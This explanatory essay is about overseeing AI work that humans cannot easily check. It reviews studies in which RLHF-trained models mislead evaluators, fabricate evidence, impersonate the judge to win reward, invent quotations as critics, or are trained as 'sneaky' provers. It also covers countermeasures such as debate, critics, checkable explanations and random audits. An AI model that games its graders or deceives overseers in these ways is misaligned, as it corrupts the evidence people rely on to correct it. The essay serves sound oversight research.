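Suppose half of a model's proposals are sound (q = 0.5), and the overseer approves 90% of the sound ones (t = 0.9) and 40% of the unsound ones (f = 0.4). The overseer then approves 65% of all proposals. If the model makes 60% of its proposals sound, approval rises to 70%. If it instead learns to get 60% of its unsound proposals approved, approval rises to 75%. After that, making more proposals sound raises approval by less, because the gap between the two approval rates, t − f, has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3.

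Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that imitates human ratings. Wen and colleagues used it on small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten for each program. They approved the trained models' work more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. They also accepted more of the wrong answers:

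| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people much less.

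Later work casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, found that the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, so in most cases the model couldn't have known the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a version of the critique published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training when the critics gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. The critics tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

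Wen and colleagues replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because busy people can't check long sources either. This is a weak defence of the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, which the paper claimed to study. But a reward model given an argument without its source is much like an overseer who has only the author's account. The missing text may not fully explain the original result. When the critics cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

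In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the problem in a newer experiment without hiding the question from anyone. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The trained model declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone and inserted comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Because the judge was an AI, the experiment doesn't show how often people would fall for the same tricks.

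*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model was rewarded only for how far it shifted a listener's belief. Against stubborn listeners, the model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. Most developers don't reward persuasion directly, but an overseer who can't check anything may reward it unintentionally.

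### How persuasive an AI author can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that careful reading lets an overseer see through persuasion. AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, chose the political issues they expected to argue best, and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

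The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

The extra claims were about equally associated with persuasion whether or not they were accurate, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up. In earlier experiments with 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and that the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy.

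These people were survey participants discussing policy, with no duty to catch mistakes. An overseer with time and sources should do better. The AI's effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but an overseer may have approved the proposal before then. A sensible precaution is to limit the length of the author's account and the number of claims in it, and to let the overseer read at their own pace. This reduces the author's advantage, though a strict limit may also cut evidence the overseer needs.

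### Grading decisions by their results

The grader can avoid relying on the author's account by carrying out the proposal and grading the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) applies this to the choice of experiments in AI research. A model receives one of eight open-ended research problems and decides which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs them and reports what happened. The model draws conclusions and designs the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

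The grade compares how much serial computing different researchers need to reach the same score:

multiplier = computing the expert used / computing the model used.

A multiplier of 2.3 means that a model reaches in 10 hours the score an expert needs 23 hours to reach. Claude Opus 5.5 had this multiplier overall when compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but excludes 1, which would mean equal speed.

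A leading model chose experiments better than experts did when graded on results, while another model predicted researchers' preferences poorly in TASTE. The models and tasks differ, but the findings are compatible, because a model can disagree with experts about which proposal sounds best and still make good decisions.

Presentation can still affect TasteVal results somewhat, because the coding agent has to understand the model's instructions. But if clearer instructions lead to better results, the clarity was useful.

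Someone also has to choose which result to count. Leading models have doubled their ability every 3.0 months since December 2025 as measured by the computing multiplier, but they have doubled it only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, as measured by their final scores.

Luck is a bigger problem for strategy, where each decision may have only one outcome. Suppose one adviser's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. After 100 plans each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the worse adviser could still be ahead. Asking advisers for a probability of success in advance makes each result more informative, but the results take just as long to arrive.

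Developers can train and test a model's judgment on work that produces results quickly, then use it on work that doesn't. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators says it is uncertain how well that judgment would carry over. Developers can also train models on institutions' past decisions. Gong and colleagues trained models on journals' publication decisions and found that they judged research pitches better than the leading models did. But the prose may influence editors too, so a model that learns from their decisions may also learn their taste in writing.

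### Checking the parts

When the overseer can't wait for the result, they can look for parts of the work that outside evidence can settle. Suppose a model advises a water company to replace its oldest pipes instead of installing leak sensors. The overseer can check the company's repair records to see whether old pipes leak more, redo the cost calculation in a spreadsheet, and confirm the price with a contractor. They still have to assess the rest, a forecast and a judgment about priorities, by reading.

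Formal proofs are the ideal case, because a person only has to read the short statement and a program checks the rest. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, calls this "shrinking what humans have to oversee". The water company has no equivalent statement, because nobody can write down everything that would make the plan good.

Checking a few parts gives limited assurance. If the recommendation depends on ten independent facts, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It makes sense to start with the facts that would reverse the recommendation if they were wrong. The exact quote for sensors, for example, hardly matters if they still look worse at half that price.

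The author also influences which parts the overseer thinks to check. The water company's report might omit that lowering the pressure could stop many leaks at almost no cost. An overseer who lists the options and the decisive questions before reading the report is more likely to notice the omission.

The overseer has to check the parts as well as separate them. Kenton and colleagues required the model to write solutions in short numbered steps but gave the judge no new way to check them. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

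### Adding a critic or an opposing debater

If the overseer doesn't know where to look for mistakes, another model might find them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

In early tests with language models, the benefit of debate depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were 88% accurate with a debate and 60% without one, while weaker AI judges were 76% accurate with a debate and 48% without. The debaters could quote the story, so they gave the judge evidence as well as arguments. Another 2024 study found that debate had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly when the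 judge could already see all the material.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when the judge heard only the solver defend its own answer. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

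In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on a critic. They also found that rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less work. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, and a program could check every answer in these tests.

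*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used questions closer to those an overseer faces. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for competing claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, with three turns of up to 100 words each. People and weaker models chose between the two claims before and after the debate. For comparison, other judges heard a single advocate, who defended the false claim half the time.

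| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is statistically significant, but it overstates the difference between the procedures because the debate group happened to start lower. The debate group finished about 9 points ahead of the single-advocate group. It had about 90 people, so the margin of error on 57.6% is around 10 points, a range that includes the 50% expected by chance. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's rise was significant and Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not.

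Critics may matter more in training, where the author keeps adapting to the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. If a share r of the judge's votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. The critic therefore recovered

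(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak. An overseer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the training, so a stable result is worth more than two extra points.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. Without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded for winning. When the judge was weaker still, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the judge then, even though the reply was full of capital letters and accusations.

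All of this was in mathematics, where the judge could in principle work out the answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjective work.

### Explanations that a weaker checker can verify

A developer can also train a model to write explanations that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the model played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. Then they retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

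As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, because the same training had made correct solutions clearer and wrong ones more convincing.

The method helps when the overseer knows that the author was trained to be helpful, or has a verifier trained on the sneaky author's tricks. Clarity alone is not evidence that an answer is right. Elasky and colleagues note that this kind of training aims for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Training the verifier also requires examples with known answers, which are scarce for strategies and research proposals. It is reasonable to train on mathematics and hope that clear explanation transfers to these tasks, but the overseer should test whether it does.

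### Re-examining a random sample in depth

An overseer who can't examine every case closely can still examine a few random ones thoroughly. If 5% of the cases are faulty, the probability that n random cases include no faulty one is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If all 59 turn out to be sound, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. The same number is enough whether there are a thousand cases in total or a million.

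The calculation assumes that the examination always recognises a faulty case. If it catches only a share d of them, 0.95 becomes 1 − 0.05d. With d = 0.5, the overseer needs 119 cases. The evaluators in the first row of the table from Wen and colleagues caught only about 35% of the trained model's wrong answers, which would raise the number to 171. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled like other readers. The re-examination therefore has to use new evidence, such as a rerun of the analysis from the raw data, because rereading the same account slowly may only persuade the overseer again.

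Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If three of the 59 cases are faulty, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 14%.

In training, the audits also have to make the expected reward for unsound work negative. Suppose the overseer audits 2% of proposals and each audit catches 80% of the unsound ones, so 98.4% of unsound proposals go undetected. If each undetected one earns a reward of 1, the penalty for being caught has to exceed 0.984/0.016 = 61.5. Rare penalties of that size make the training signal noisy, so auditing more often is usually better. The model shouldn't be able to predict which proposals the overseer will audit.

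### More evidence or a more even contest

A critic can give the overseer something to check, or can simply argue as well as the author. A simple model separates the two effects. Let the chance that the judge chooses the right side be

σ(e + p_right − p_wrong),

where e is the weight of the evidence that the judge can check, the two p terms are how persuasive each side is, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose an unsound proposal has a persuasiveness of 1 and nobody opposes it. A judge who can't check anything rejects it σ(−1) = 27% of the time. An equally persuasive opponent raises this to σ(0) = 50%, which is fairer but no better than tossing a coin. If the opponent also points out an error that the judge can confirm, and e rises to 1.5, the judge is right σ(1.5) = 82% of the time.

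Grading by results and re-examining a sample from the raw data both add evidence in this sense. Checking parts of the work adds evidence about those parts. Critics and clear explanations add evidence only if the judge can and does check their claims. Otherwise, critics just make the contest more even, and clear explanations just make the writing more convincing.

Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about a topic, and found that debate made each group more convinced of what it already believed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of judges with false beliefs from 10.9% to 3.9%. Discussion among the judges afterwards mostly moved them towards the majority view, whether or not it was right.

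Voting may have helped the human judges because they made different mistakes, but it can't remove a shared preference for polished writing. An overseer can test what a procedure contributes by running it on questions with known answers, with equally capable debaters on both sides, and counting how often the side defending the correct answer wins.

### Acting on a grade that is partly about style

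Sometimes the overseer has to decide before better evidence is available. They should then treat a high grade as weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose proposals average 6 out of 10, and audits suggest that half the variance in grades reflects quality while the rest reflects style and chance. If those influences are independent of quality, the best estimate for a proposal that scores 9 is

6 + 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 7.5.

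Small differences in grades are even less reliable. If rewriting a proposal in a bolder tone typically moves its grade by 0.6, then proposals graded 8.1 and 7.8 are effectively tied. The overseer can use the grades to draw up a shortlist, then set a measure of success and run a small trial to choose between the leading proposals.

How sure the overseer needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as it does for a model deciding whether to answer a question. If failure would do nine times as much harm as success would do good, approving a plan makes sense only when the chance that it is sound exceeds 90%. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, human judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. That accuracy could justify a low-stakes pilot, but not a decision that requires 90%. For such a decision, the overseer should get more evidence,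 divide the plan into reversible steps, or reject it.

A developer who trains a model on such a grade should compare it regularly with audited results. Fifty-nine audits are too few, because if about 70% of the work is sound, the standard error is 6 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,100 audits. The developer should stop training on that grade when approval keeps rising but the audited results don't.
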